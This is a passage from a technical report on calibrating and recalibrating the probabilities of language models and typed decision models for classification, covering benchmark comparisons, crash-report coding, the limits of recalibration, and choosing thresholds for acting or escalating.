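|---|---|---|---|---|
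| Is a tweet about content moderation? (2023 tweets) | Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.842 | 0.796 |
| Sentiment of tweets about court decisions | Correlation | 0.740 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Type of terrorist attack | Accuracy | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.680 |
| Is a news article about conflict? | F1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Which of two survey answers shows more knowledge? | F1 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| Position of speeches on coal subsidies | Correlation | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
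| Left–right position of a party, from its name | Correlation | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.755 |
| Democracy ratings of a country, from its name | Correlation | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Jev did best on the last two tasks, where the model is given only a name and has to rely on what it learned in training. The experts' ratings were public before developers trained these models, so the models may partly be reproducing them. Jev did worst, relative to the other two, on the speeches. For that task, Denney and DiGiuseppe had to give Jev nine described levels instead of the scale from 0 to 100 that the other two used, which may have made it somewhat less accurate.

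The trained classifier ConfliBERT, an encoder for texts about political conflict, was far ahead on the news articles, with an F1 of 0.681 in the original study. It also classified attack types best. For that task, its developers had trained it on incidents up to 2016 from the same database, and few researchers starting a new project have that many labels.

Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on eight tasks, but this lead did not always hold when the method changed. For the pairs of survey answers, it disappeared when the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For attack types, GPT-6 Luna was better calibrated than Jev when GPT-6 Luna wrote its probabilities in the reply. Qwen had a lower ECE than Jev on the four tasks that compare pairs of texts, but a higher one on three of the four labelling tasks and on both tasks that used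 only names.

### Eighteen annotation tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki covered a wider range of social science, with 7,977 items from 18 tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15. Jev had a lower macro-F1 than the best language model on 14 of the 15, with a median gap of 11.6 points. The comparison slightly favours the language models because the best of 19 was chosen for each task after the results were known. Even the best language model scored lower than the 2023 encoders on 9 of the 17 tasks with an available score.

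The best language model for a task typically cost 44 times as much as Jev. All 18 tasks together cost $0.21 with Jev and $62.99 with Claude Fable 5.1. Some cheap open models came close to Jev's price. Gemma 4 31B cost $0.055 per 1,000 items, compared with $0.027 for Jev, and had a slightly higher median macro-F1 (0.611 versus 0.581).

Denney and DiGiuseppe found that Jev saved no money over GPT-6 Luna at the lower prices OpenAI charges for answers that can wait up to a day. Luna cost less on six of their seven tasks. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, Luna cost more than four times as much as Jev, probably largely because they let it reason briefly before answering, whereas in Denney and DiGiuseppe's study it wrote only about four tokens per answer. The factor of 44 therefore applies to a researcher who would otherwise pay for one of the strongest models. Jev was also faster, taking 0.09 to 0.27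 seconds per decision compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna.

Jev's median ECE over the 15 tasks was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models, all of which had to state their confidence as text. Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.075) did better, but part of their lead comes from the choice of bins. When each bin held the same number of cases instead of covering the same width, Sonnet 5's ECE was 0.156 and Jev's was 0.154, though Opus 5 stayed ahead at 0.089.

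A single model's calibration varied so much between tasks that these medians are a poor guide to any one task. On features of Indian English, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison. They had expected it to be badly calibrated there because models often do worse on dialects.

They also fitted one temperature per model on the three pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15:

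| | Fitted temperature | Median ECE before | Median ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.4 | 0.312 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 0.233 | 0.076 |
| Opus 5 | 1.6 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Jev | 2.7 | 0.157 | 0.121 |

Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that a small set of labels can make cheap language models as well calibrated as the best ones. This holds when calibration is measured by ECE, but Llama 4 Scout's result is less useful than its ECE suggests. A temperature of 8.4 turns stated confidences of 0.70 and 0.95 into 0.53 and 0.59, which leaves little difference in confidence for a program to use in telling good answers from bad ones.

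### Crash reports

Texas police write a short account of each crash and fill in a form with boxes for causes such as alcohol or fatigue. The accounts often mention causes the officer didn't record in the boxes. Rafe and Das spent $30.22 to have Jev answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, including 16 about whether the text mentions a certain factor.

To check the answers, three trained coders read 400 of the accounts and judged only what the text said. They made 2,416 usable judgments, which Rafe and Das weighted to represent all the accounts. Two language models stated probabilities for the same questions.

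| | F1 | ECE | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

These ECEs look very low next to those from other fields, but the factors are rare, appearing in only 2.7% of cases on average. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, so adding up its probabilities would overstate the number of cases by almost 80%.

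Jev's slope of 1.63 means its probabilities were not extreme enough, and its intercept of −0.82 means they were too high overall. Together, they imply a true rate of about 0.02% when Jev returned 0.01 and about 31% when it returned 0.50. Its probabilities were too low only above about 0.79. The error at 0.01 is tiny for a single account, but Jev returned that value for a large share of the accounts.

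The lowest probability Jev returned in 2.4 million answers to these questions was also 0.01. Its probabilities therefore can't be calibrated for a factor that occurs in fewer than 1% of accounts, however well it ranks them. In an extreme example, Jev gave 0.12% of accounts a probability above 0.5 of mentioning pregnancy, but its average probability was 1.18%, and accounts given 0.01 contributed 80% of that average.

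Rafe and Das fitted corrections on half of the accounts and tested them on the other half. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each reduced the ECE to 0.0069, and Platt scaling brought the slope to 0.97. Rafe and Das also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 factors with at least 20 positive labels; the other five had too few. This helped with ten of the 11, and the median ECE fell from 0.0261 to 0.0034. The exception was vehicle defects, where Jev missed almost half of the cases.

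Corrected probabilities allow better estimates of how many crashes each factor contributes to. For nine factors, the boxes on the form record 28,057 crashes a year with injuries or deaths. Rafe and Das estimate from the accounts that another 10,747 should be counted. Their estimate for phone use is 2,066 crashes a year, compared with 732 on the form, and the coders confirmed 90% of the mentions that Jev had found but the form lacked. For people not wearing seat belts, the estimate adds 1,049 crashes, but the coders confirmed only 15% of such mentions. Both factors had too few positive labels for their own correction, so the estimates rely on one fitted to all the factors together, which can be accurate on average but badly wrong for seat belts.

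The model's score also depends on what its answers are compared with. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. For drug involvement, Jev's kappa was 0.48 when Rafe and Das compared its answers with the boxes on the form, but 0.96 when they compared them with the coders' reading of the same texts.

### Where the fields agree and disagree

No model was the best calibrated everywhere. Fable 5.1 was among the best on the social science tasks but had the highest ECE of the three models on crash reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had a median ECE of 0.233 on the social science tasks, worse than Jev, but was almost perfectly calibrated on the crash reports. A company can't infer a model's calibration on one kind of task from its calibration on the other, even though the models stated their probabilities as text in both cases.

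At the top of the scale, Jev was much too confident on search results but not confident enough on crash reports. A plausible reason is that the crash questions were matters of fact, such as whether an account mentions a deer, and the coders agreed on 99% of their judgments. Rating a passage "highly relevant" depends on where the assessors draw the line, and Jev can assign a high probability to a passage being useful without any information about where that line is.

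Recalibration worked best when the labels came from the same question and similar texts. It cut Jev's error by a factor of 3.3 on crash reports and about halved it on search results from a later year. A temperature fitted on other social science tasks lowered Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) by only about a quarter, and the correction fitted on search results made its ECE worse in other domains.

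Trained classifiers also did best when they had learned from the labels the evaluators used. The fine-tuned encoders were far ahead on peer support, where the labels follow a particular definition. In search, the three cross-encoders had not been trained on the assessors' grades, and Jev and pplx-decider beat them all on the 2021 data.

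## What can recalibration not fix?

Recalibration replaces a model's probability p with g(p), where g is a function fitted to labelled cases. It can't use any information about a case that p leaves out, and it can't be more reliable than the labels used to fit g. Most failures that remain after recalibration follow from one of these two limits, and each limit needs a different remedy.

### A poor ranking stays poor

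AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which shows what every possible threshold would achieve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of frauds that a program would hold against the share of genuine invoices it would hold by mistake. Suppose g is strictly increasing, so that a higher p always gives a higher g(p). Then

p ≥ t exactly when g(p) ≥ g(t)

If recalibration applies a strictly increasing function g to the scores, a program with threshold t on the old scale holds the same invoices as one with threshold g(t) on the new scale. Recalibration therefore doesn't change the ROC curve, the area under it, or the best F1 and lowest cost achievable at any threshold. For a yes-or-no score, this applies to temperature scaling and to Platt scaling with a positive slope.

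Isotonic regression can give two different scores the same corrected value, but it never reverses their order. Each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair in the AUROC. In the earlier example of eight invoices, the original scores placed the fraud above the genuine invoice in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.69. After isotonic regression, the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. It rises because the algorithm pools cases where their labels are out of order, so on the labels used for fitting, the ties mostly replace wrong pairs. The increase does not provide any better way to select invoices, because every threshold on the corrected scores selects a group that some threshold on the original scores could already select.

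With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, and per-class biases can change which option is chosen. But if two cases have identical probabilities before correction, they will also have identical probabilities after it.

Jev's results on AGB-DE, the German consumer contracts on which its ECE was 0.264, are an example of a weak ranking. Deußer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.784, so a void clause outscores a valid one about 78% of the time. But only 4.9% of the clauses are void, so flagging even a fifth of the valid ones produces almost four false alarms for every void clause in the set. Jev's F1 was 0.204 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.09 for flagging everything. Deußer and colleagues looked for a better threshold on 1,000 labelled clauses outside the test set but found none. Recalibration could lower the ECE by moving the probabilities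 towards the base rate, but it would not make Jev better at finding void clauses.

On UNFAIR-ToS, a similar set of clauses from online terms of service, Jev's average AUROC was 0.994. A threshold of 0.5 gave a micro-F1 of 0.499, and tuned thresholds raised it to 0.748. The ranking was excellent and only the scale was wrong, so a few labels were enough to correct the scale. The two F1 scores at 0.5 don't show this difference, so a team should check the AUROC before it tries to correct the scores.

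A model can have a low ECE after recalibration and still be useless. Rafe and Das fitted a temperature to the English version of Laya, and its ECE on the workflow decisions fell from 0.156 to 0.068 because the temperature made the probabilities nearly equal. Its accuracy was 36.6%, below the 47.0% of a baseline that never read the case. Rafe and Das write that "scaling cannot create resolution". Better discrimination has to come from a stronger model, more information in the input, better questions or training on the task's labels.

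### Different risks behind the same score

Suppose a model gives 200 invoices a fraud probability of 0.7. 100 come from new suppliers, and 90 of those are fraudulent. The other 100 come from established suppliers, and 50 of those are fraudulent. In total, 140 of the 200 are fraudulent, or 70%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these invoices. But 0.7 is too low for the invoices from new suppliers and too high for the rest.

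Whether this matters depends on the threshold. At 0.10, the program holds both groups and loses nothing. Now suppose it must decide whether to reject an invoice outright. Rejecting a genuine invoice costs 80, and failing to reject a fraudulent one costs 20, because a clerk will probably catch it later. The threshold is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8, so the program rejects none of the 200 invoices and loses 140 × 20 = 2,800. With a separate rate for each group, it would reject only the new suppliers' invoices and lose 10 × 80 + 50 × 20 = 1,800.

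Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the part of a model's error that comes from such mixtures, which researchers call the grouping loss. Let c be the true rate among all cases that share a score p, and let q be the true rate for cases with the same full input. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

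The terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. For the 200 invoices they are 0, 0.04 and 0.17, which add up to a Brier score of 0.21. The best possible recalibration replaces p with c, which removes the calibration loss. It doesn't change the grouping loss, because the same cases still share a score. Murphy's decomposition doesn't separate the grouping loss from the irreducible loss, so a team can't tell from Murphy's three terms whether a better model is possible.

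The true rates q are unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss:

1. They sort the cases into bins by score.
2. On half of the data, a decision tree splits each bin into regions where the outcome is more or less common.
3. On the other half, they measure the rate in each region. The spread between regions gives the bound, after they subtract what chance and the width of the bins would produce.

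ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most of the 15 image classifiers tested on these pictures had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic regression didn't remove it. One of them, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall after the correction but still far too confident on some kinds of picture and not confident enough on others. On ordinary photographs, grouping loss was small or absent.

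Perez-Lebel and colleagues saw the same pattern in BART, a language model they trained on five topics to judge whether a question belonged to a stated topic. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but found it on five new ones, both before and after recalibration. Prompted LLMs and typed decision models often work on tasks they weren't trained for, so they may be more exposed to hidden mixtures than a classifier fine-tuned on a company's own cases. The experiment doesn't settle this, since it included neither kind of model.

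### Calibration for many groups at once

If a team knows which groups differ, it can fit a separate correction for each, as the researchers did for individual factors in the Texas crash reports. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to many overlapping groups in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their requirement, multicalibration, starts from a list of groups and a small tolerance α. Leaving aside combinations with very few cases, for every group G and every probability v that the model returns,

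|P(Y = 1 | p(X) = v, X in G) − v| ≤ α

If "new suppliers" is on the list, the model that gives everyone 0.7 fails, because the true rate in that group is 0.9. The standard algorithm looks for such violations and corrects them one at a time. It raises the probability for new suppliers by 0.2, to 0.9, and then lowers the probability for established suppliers by 0.2, to their true rate of 0.5. Each correction covers half of the invoices and reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so together they remove the whole grouping loss of 0.04. The process has to end because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

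Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated model only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that patching never increases the squared loss, but that each patch makes the model more complex.

The larger problem is the number of labels needed. Estimating a rate near 0.7 to within 0.1 takes about 80 labelled cases. With ten ranges of probability and 20 separate groups, there are 200 rates to estimate, which would take about 16,000 cases even if they were spread evenly. Fitting a temperature takes 50 to 100. Holding back so much data can also make the underlying model worse. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which, on some benchmark tasks, methods aimed only at ordinary calibration gave better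 multicalibration than setting data aside for patching. Cheaper, weak labels, which carry only partial information about the right answer, may help. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), patching with weak labels could improve models trained on clean ones.

A team with a few hundred labels should check calibration in two or three groups it has reason to worry about. Recalibration cannot fix miscalibration within these groups if nothing in the input distinguishes them.

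### New data and new tasks

Corrections also go out of date. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that recalibration needs fresh, representative data and may need to be repeated if the cases change significantly. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested this on increasingly corrupted images. Temperature scaling worked well on clean test images, but calibration got worse as the corruption increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration on the corrupted images.

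A formula for base rates isn't always enough, as the earlier model B shows. It gave 0.9 to 200 invoices, of which 160 were fraudulent, and 0.1 to 800, of which 40 were. Platt scaling corrected these values to 0.80 and 0.05. Suppose fraudsters now learn to imitate ordinary invoices, so that half of the 160 frauds that scored 0.9 now score 0.1. The overall fraud rate is still 20%, so the base-rate formula leaves the corrected values at 0.80 and 0.05, but the true rates at the two scores are now 67% and 14%.

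At a threshold of 0.10, the program keeps paying the 880 invoices that it scores at 5% risk. The 120 frauds among them cost 10,800, while holding all 880 would cost 7,600. With fresh labels, the team could refit the correction and avoid that loss, but refitting wouldn't restore the model's AUROC, which has fallen from 0.875 to 0.675. The team would have to retrain the model on the new kind of fraud or give it information that the fraudsters can't imitate.

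A correction can fail even when only the number of options changes. The table shows Kev-9B's ECE in Rafe and Das's tests without its stored temperature of 2.30, with that temperature, and with a further temperature fitted for each task.

| | No temperature | Stored temperature | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions (2 to 5 options) | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Four social-science tasks, pooled (2 to 6 options) | 0.295 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
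| CLINC-150 (150 options) | 0.051 | 0.377 | 0.046 |

The stored temperature helped a little on the workflows and a lot on the social-science tasks, but it multiplied the calibration error by seven on the 150 intents. Kev-0.8B's temperature also raised its ECE there, from 0.090 to 0.254. In this case, refitting one number brought the error back down. But a team has to know that the temperature needs refitting, and they can't tell from accuracy because a temperature doesn't change any answers.

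### Rules that the label names leave out

Recalibration cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Jev scored below the original method on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan assigned each shortfall a main cause. In 18 cases, the cause was an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. Four shortfalls were attributed to large sets of labels, one to coarse probabilities, and 11 to other or unclear causes. These counts are approximate because a language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them.

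In one set of hateful posts, for example, the annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150. A per-class bias could raise Jev's count to 150, but it would add the posts that already looked most like literal incitement, which aren't necessarily the ones that promote a hate group.

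If missing conventions cause the errors, stating them should help. Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences that described conventions from their optimised questions and added them to the original questions. This raised scores after recalibration by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The complete optimised questions added 14.4 points, so the stated conventions account for only part of what a model can learn from labels. Deleting the same sentences from the optimised questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which wasn't significantly different from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

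Writing down the rules is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. If it isn't enough, labelled examples can convey conventions that the annotators may never have put into words. A team can't tell from the task description whether it will need these examples. Jev matched the original method on some tasks whose label definitions refer to annotation guidelines, and fell short on many whose definitions don't.

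### Probabilities rounded to zero

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so an option at 0.004 and one at 0.000001 both come back as 0, and a correction has to treat them alike. Suppose 140 of 150 intents come back as 0, and the right one is among them in 1.8% of cases. The best g can do is give each of the 140 a probability of about 0.018 / 140, or 0.00013. These probabilities are right on average, but a program still can't use them to pick out the more likely intents among the 140.

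Šuppa and Kopčan measured the 1.8% rate on CLINC150 while replacing a model in a system that returns a short list of intents and may omit the right one at most 1% of the time. Jev's zeros already exceeded that limit, so the system could meet it only by listing every intent for every request. That made the list useless, even though Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time. Microsoft's decision model, which doesn't round to two decimals, narrowed the list to a single intent for 84.9% of the requests.

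Rounding matters much less for a threshold in the middle of the scale. When Rafe and Das rounded Qwen3.6-27B's probabilities to two decimals, the share of workflow decisions it could make with at most 5% errors stayed at 42%. Rounding is also mainly a problem for Choice questions, since Jev's yes-or-no answers seem never to go below 0.01.

A program that needs small probabilities should use a model that returns more decimals, or an open model whose logits it can read. Splitting a long list into two shorter questions is a less attractive alternative. When Rafe and Das had Jev choose one of ten domains and then an intent within it, accuracy on CLINC-150 fell from 91.3% to 67.3%, because Jev chose the right domain only 70.3% of the time.

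### Answers that contradict each other

A model can be well calibrated on each of two questions and still give answers that can't both be right. Suppose it gives an invoice a 0.12 probability of being fraudulent and, when asked separately, a 0.94 probability of being genuine, which implies a fraud risk of 0.06. If the program holds invoices with a fraud risk above 0.10 and pays the rest, what happens to this one depends on how the developer phrased the question.

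In *Beyond Calibration* (a different paper from the one on grouping loss), Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether Jev's probabilities were consistent with each other. They used 160 items, and exactly one of three labels applied to each. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked which of the three applied.

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between identical requests would produce. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-token probabilities. With the second method, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's errors were largest where it was least certain, averaging 0.142 for answers between 0.3 and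 0.7 and 0.018 for answers below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Jev's three separate yes-or-no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Recalibration could remove this average excess, but not the contradictions within single cases. Suppose two invoices both get 0.30 for "fraudulent", but 0.75 and 0.60 for "genuine". Recalibrating the first question must give both invoices the same value, so each invoice's two probabilities can add up to 1 only if recalibrating the second question also maps 0.75 and 0.60 to the same value. That would discard whatever information the two scores carried about how the invoices differ.

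Li and colleagues recommend a single Choice question when exactly one option applies, because its probabilities always add up to one. They also advise against combining probabilities from different forms of question in one rule. Jev's yes-or-no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes-or-no answers didn't bring them closer. A threshold tuned on one form may therefore be wrong for the other. Choice probabilities can still be wrong even though they add up to one. Choice had the largest errors of any form in the tests where the true probability was known, so a team still has to check Choice's calibration on labelled cases.

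### Option names that outweigh definitions

In a typed decision model, each option has a short name and a definition, and a developer writes the company's rule in the definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested whether open models follow that rule. On three ordinary classification tasks, a version of Laya was 84.9% accurate with names and definitions and 85.6% accurate without the definitions. When each option had the name of a different class but kept its correct definition, accuracy fell to 13.6%.

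The model's confidence also became misleading. With ordinary names, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.812. With the misleading names, the AUROC was 0.243, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. A program that accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a person would tend to accept the wrong answers and send on the correct ones. Recalibrating with an increasing function cannot fix this, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, so a team monitoring that average might not notice the problem.

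Azizi and colleagues traced the cause to a single expression in the code. Laya puts each option's name in front of its definition in the model's input. VON, another open model, puts in only the definition, and its answers stayed the same when the names changed. The researchers changed that expression in both models without changing any weights. Laya's answers stopped depending on the names, while VON's accuracy under misleading names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Ordinary language models had the same weakness when the researchers scored the option names as replies, so it isn't limited to typed decision models.

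Rafe and Das tested Jev with the same swap of "yes" and "no" that they tried on language models. On workflow questions, Jev changed its answer in 50.5% of cases, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31. Platt scaling with a negative slope would raise the AUROC to 0.69, still far below 0.89. Giving the options neutral names works much better. With digits or random strings as names, Jev changed at most 2.8% of its answers.

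Developers seldom swap names on purpose, but a name such as "escalate" can pull against a detailed rule about when to escalate. Azizi and colleagues wrote seven such rules for support tickets and compared several remedies on the same version of Laya:

| Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the options A and B | 74.2% | 89.3% |
| Divide out the probabilities for an empty ticket | 74.2% | 78.1% |
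| Tell the model to ignore the names | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Ask with both sets of names and set aside disagreements | 74.2% | 89.2% on the remaining 81% of tickets |

Neutral names aren't always better. They lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7% on ordinary tasks, where a name like "positive" already conveys most of what matters. Dividing out the empty-ticket probabilities is also risky, since it reduced VON to guessing. Before choosing a remedy, a developer can check whether names matter, without labeled examples, by sending the same question twice with different names. If the probabilities differ by more than they normally do between repeated requests, the names are affecting the answer.

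Neutral names don't prevent every problem with wording. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, all four typed decision models returned almost the same probability, even though the correct answers had reversed. VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. Developers should phrase such questions positively and reverse the answer in code.

### Calibrated to the wrong answers

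Recalibration fits a model's probabilities to a set of labels. If those labels come from another model, as they do in the typed-decisions benchmark, the recalibrated probability g(p) estimates the chance that the other model would give the same answer.

Suppose a teacher model labels a company's invoices. It flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. In a group where the true fraud rate is q, the share it flags is

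r = 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q)

A correction that fits these labels perfectly returns r. It returns 0.725 where the true rate is 0.90, and 0.10 where the true rate is 0.07. In the second case, a program with a threshold of 0.10 holds invoices that it should pay. A reliability diagram drawn with the teacher's labels would show no error.

In principle, a team can undo the distortion with q = (r − 0.05) / 0.75 if it knows the teacher's two error rates. Those rates must also be the same for every kind of invoice, which is unlikely because models make more mistakes on hard cases. The team would need about 60 confirmed frauds to estimate the 80% detection rate to within ten points, and about 460 confirmed genuine invoices to estimate the 5% false-positive rate to within two. A team with those labels would do better to fit Platt scaling on them, because that doesn't depend on the teacher's mistakes.

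## How should a probability decide between acting and escalating?

After a team has corrected its probabilities as far as its labels allow, it still needs a rule for when the program should act and when it should pass a case to a stronger model or a person. Most such rules compare a probability with a threshold, which the team can calculate from its costs or tune on labelled cases.

### Calculate the threshold or tune it?

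The team can calculate a threshold by recalibrating the model and applying the cost formula from the first section. It can instead tune a threshold by leaving the probabilities unchanged, trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

The earlier model B gives a fraud probability of 0.1 to 800 invoices, 40 of them fraudulent, and 0.9 to 200 invoices, 160 of them fraudulent. The earlier costs of 10 for a wrong hold and 90 for a missed fraud give a threshold of 0.10, so without recalibration the program holds all 1,000 invoices, at a cost of 8,000. After Platt scaling it holds only the 200 riskier ones, and the cost falls to 4,000. Tuning the threshold instead gives the same result, because any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 costs 4,000 on these invoices and no other threshold does better.

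If the cost of a missed fraud rises to 270, the calculated threshold falls to 10/280, or 0.036, and the program with recalibrated probabilities immediately starts holding every invoice, which is now the cheaper policy. A team with a tuned threshold has to notice the change and tune again. Tuning needs only a good ranking, so it is enough for a single yes-or-no decision with fixed costs. Recalibration is better if costs vary from case to case, there are more than two actions, or other people will use the probability.

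Tuning the threshold can also be erratic with few labels. If a wrong hold costs 10 and a missed fraud costs 90, one missed fraud counts as much as nine wrong holds, so a single fraud with an unusually low score can lower the threshold a lot. A fitted temperature or Platt curve depends less on any one case.

The gains from tuning can still be large. Deußer and colleagues chose a threshold for each question on 1,000 labelled examples and applied it unchanged to the test set. Tuning helped most where Jev had answered one yes-or-no question per label and overstated the chance of yes. Besides the rise from 0.499 to 0.748 on the UNFAIR-ToS contract clauses, tuning raised macro-F1 on GoEmotions' 28 emotions from 0.243 to 0.353, with a median threshold of 0.86. But tuned thresholds don't always improve results on the test set. For detecting attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules, tuning raised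 Jev's F1 from 0.717 to 0.833 but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's from 0.743 to 0.726.

These thresholds maximise F1, which does not account for what mistakes cost. In the earlier formula, 2 × TP / (k + R), flagging one more case that has probability p of being positive adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.8, the F1-maximising threshold for a calibrated model is 0.40, however much a missed case costs.

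For automatic alerts, Husain and Saha would require that at least 80% of flagged logs contain a failure and that at least 80% of failures be flagged. They had six decision models look for failures in 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing, and only three had a threshold that met both requirements. Husain and Saha recommend choosing and testing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation. If no threshold qualifies, the team should report that instead of lowering its requirements. With only 100 logs, a measured share of 80% could easily be ten percentage points off.

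### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A program choosing among several options can act if the top probability is high enough and otherwise abstain, or pass the case on. Suppose that sending a ticket to the wrong team carries a loss of 10 and having a person check it carries a loss of 1. If the top probability is c, acting has an average loss of 10 × (1 − c), which is no more than 1 when c is at least 0.90, so the program should act at or above that threshold. Rafe and Das trace this trade-off between errors and abstention to a 1970 paper by Chow.

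Many teams set a target error rate instead. For a threshold t, coverage is the share of cases whose top probability reaches t, and risk is the share of those cases the model gets wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model handles 1,000 tickets and makes 12 errors on the 600 with the highest confidence, 40 on the top 800, and 120 on all 1,000. The risk is then 2% at 60% coverage, 5% at 80% and 12% at 100%, so a team with a 5% target can automate 80% of its tickets.

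A target for the average error rate can allow bad decisions on the last tickets added. Raising the number of automated tickets from 600 to 800 adds 28 errors, a 14% error rate on the extra 200. At the costs above, acting on those 200 costs 280, while having a person check them costs 200. The cost rule would therefore send them to a person, but under the 5% target the system automates them.

In Rafe and Das's tests, Jev could decide 93% of the CLINC-150 requests at 5% risk, 13% of the typed-decisions cases and none of the four pooled social-science tasks. On typed-decisions, its probabilities were close to calibrated, but its accuracy was only 73%. Qwen3.6-27B, read through its option codes, had the same accuracy there but could decide 42% of the cases, because its errors were more concentrated among its less confident answers.

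On the social-science tasks, every decision model got at least a fifth of its most confident tenth of answers wrong. Confidence predicted accuracy better in some of Deußer and colleagues' tests. On ANLI, a set of inference questions written to mislead models, Jev was right on 73.9% of all items and 86.9% of the half it was more confident about. On the posts with hashtag labels, the more confident half was still only 73.3% correct.

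Coverage figures can be very uncertain, because a few errors among the most confident answers determine where the curve crosses 5%. For example, Gemma-4-31B's stated probabilities had 97% coverage on CLINC-150, with a 95% interval from 65% to 100%.

### Why a held-out threshold carries no guarantee

The figures above come from thresholds chosen on the test items, which a working program can't do. A team has to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and apply it to others. If it picks the lowest threshold with a measured risk of at most 5%, the measured risk will usually be just under 5%, and the true risk may well be above 5%. With 200 accepted cases and 10 errors, chance alone makes the measured rate uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Searching through many thresholds makes underestimating the risk more likely, because the search favours thresholds that happened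 to produce few errors on the labelled cases.

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, turns the search into a series of statistical tests. Rafe and Das applied it as follows:

1. They fixed 50 candidate thresholds before looking at any data, with a target risk of 5% and a confidence level of 90%.
2. For each threshold, they counted the accepted calibration cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
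3. They calculated how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. This is the p-value of an exact binomial test.
4. A threshold passed if its p-value was at most 0.10 / 50 = 0.002. Dividing by 50, known as the Bonferroni correction, allows for the number of thresholds tried.
5. They used the lowest threshold that passed.

With at least 90% probability, the risk on new cases is then at most 5%. Even a threshold with no errors needs at least 122 accepted cases to pass the test, since 0.95^122 is just below 0.002. With 500 accepted cases, it can have at most 11 errors, or 2.2%. With 5,000, it can have an error rate of up to about 4.1%, so more labels let a team automate more cases under the same guarantee.

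The table gives the coverage, and after it the risk that Rafe and Das then measured on the test items.

| | Threshold chosen on the test items | Held-out threshold | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLINC-150* | | | |
| Jev | 93% | 93%, risk 4.9% | 53%, risk 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 97% | 95%, risk 5.3% | 51%, risk 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, readout | 86% | 85%, risk 4.9% | 25%, risk 3.9% |
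| Kev-9B | 61% | 61%, risk 4.9% | none |
| *Typed-decisions* | | | |
| Jev | 13% | 17%, risk 5.8% | 8%, risk 2.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 12% | 12%, risk 1.6% | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B, readout | 42% | 41%, risk 4.9% | 16%, risk 0.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, readout | 28% | 38%, risk 7.2% | none |

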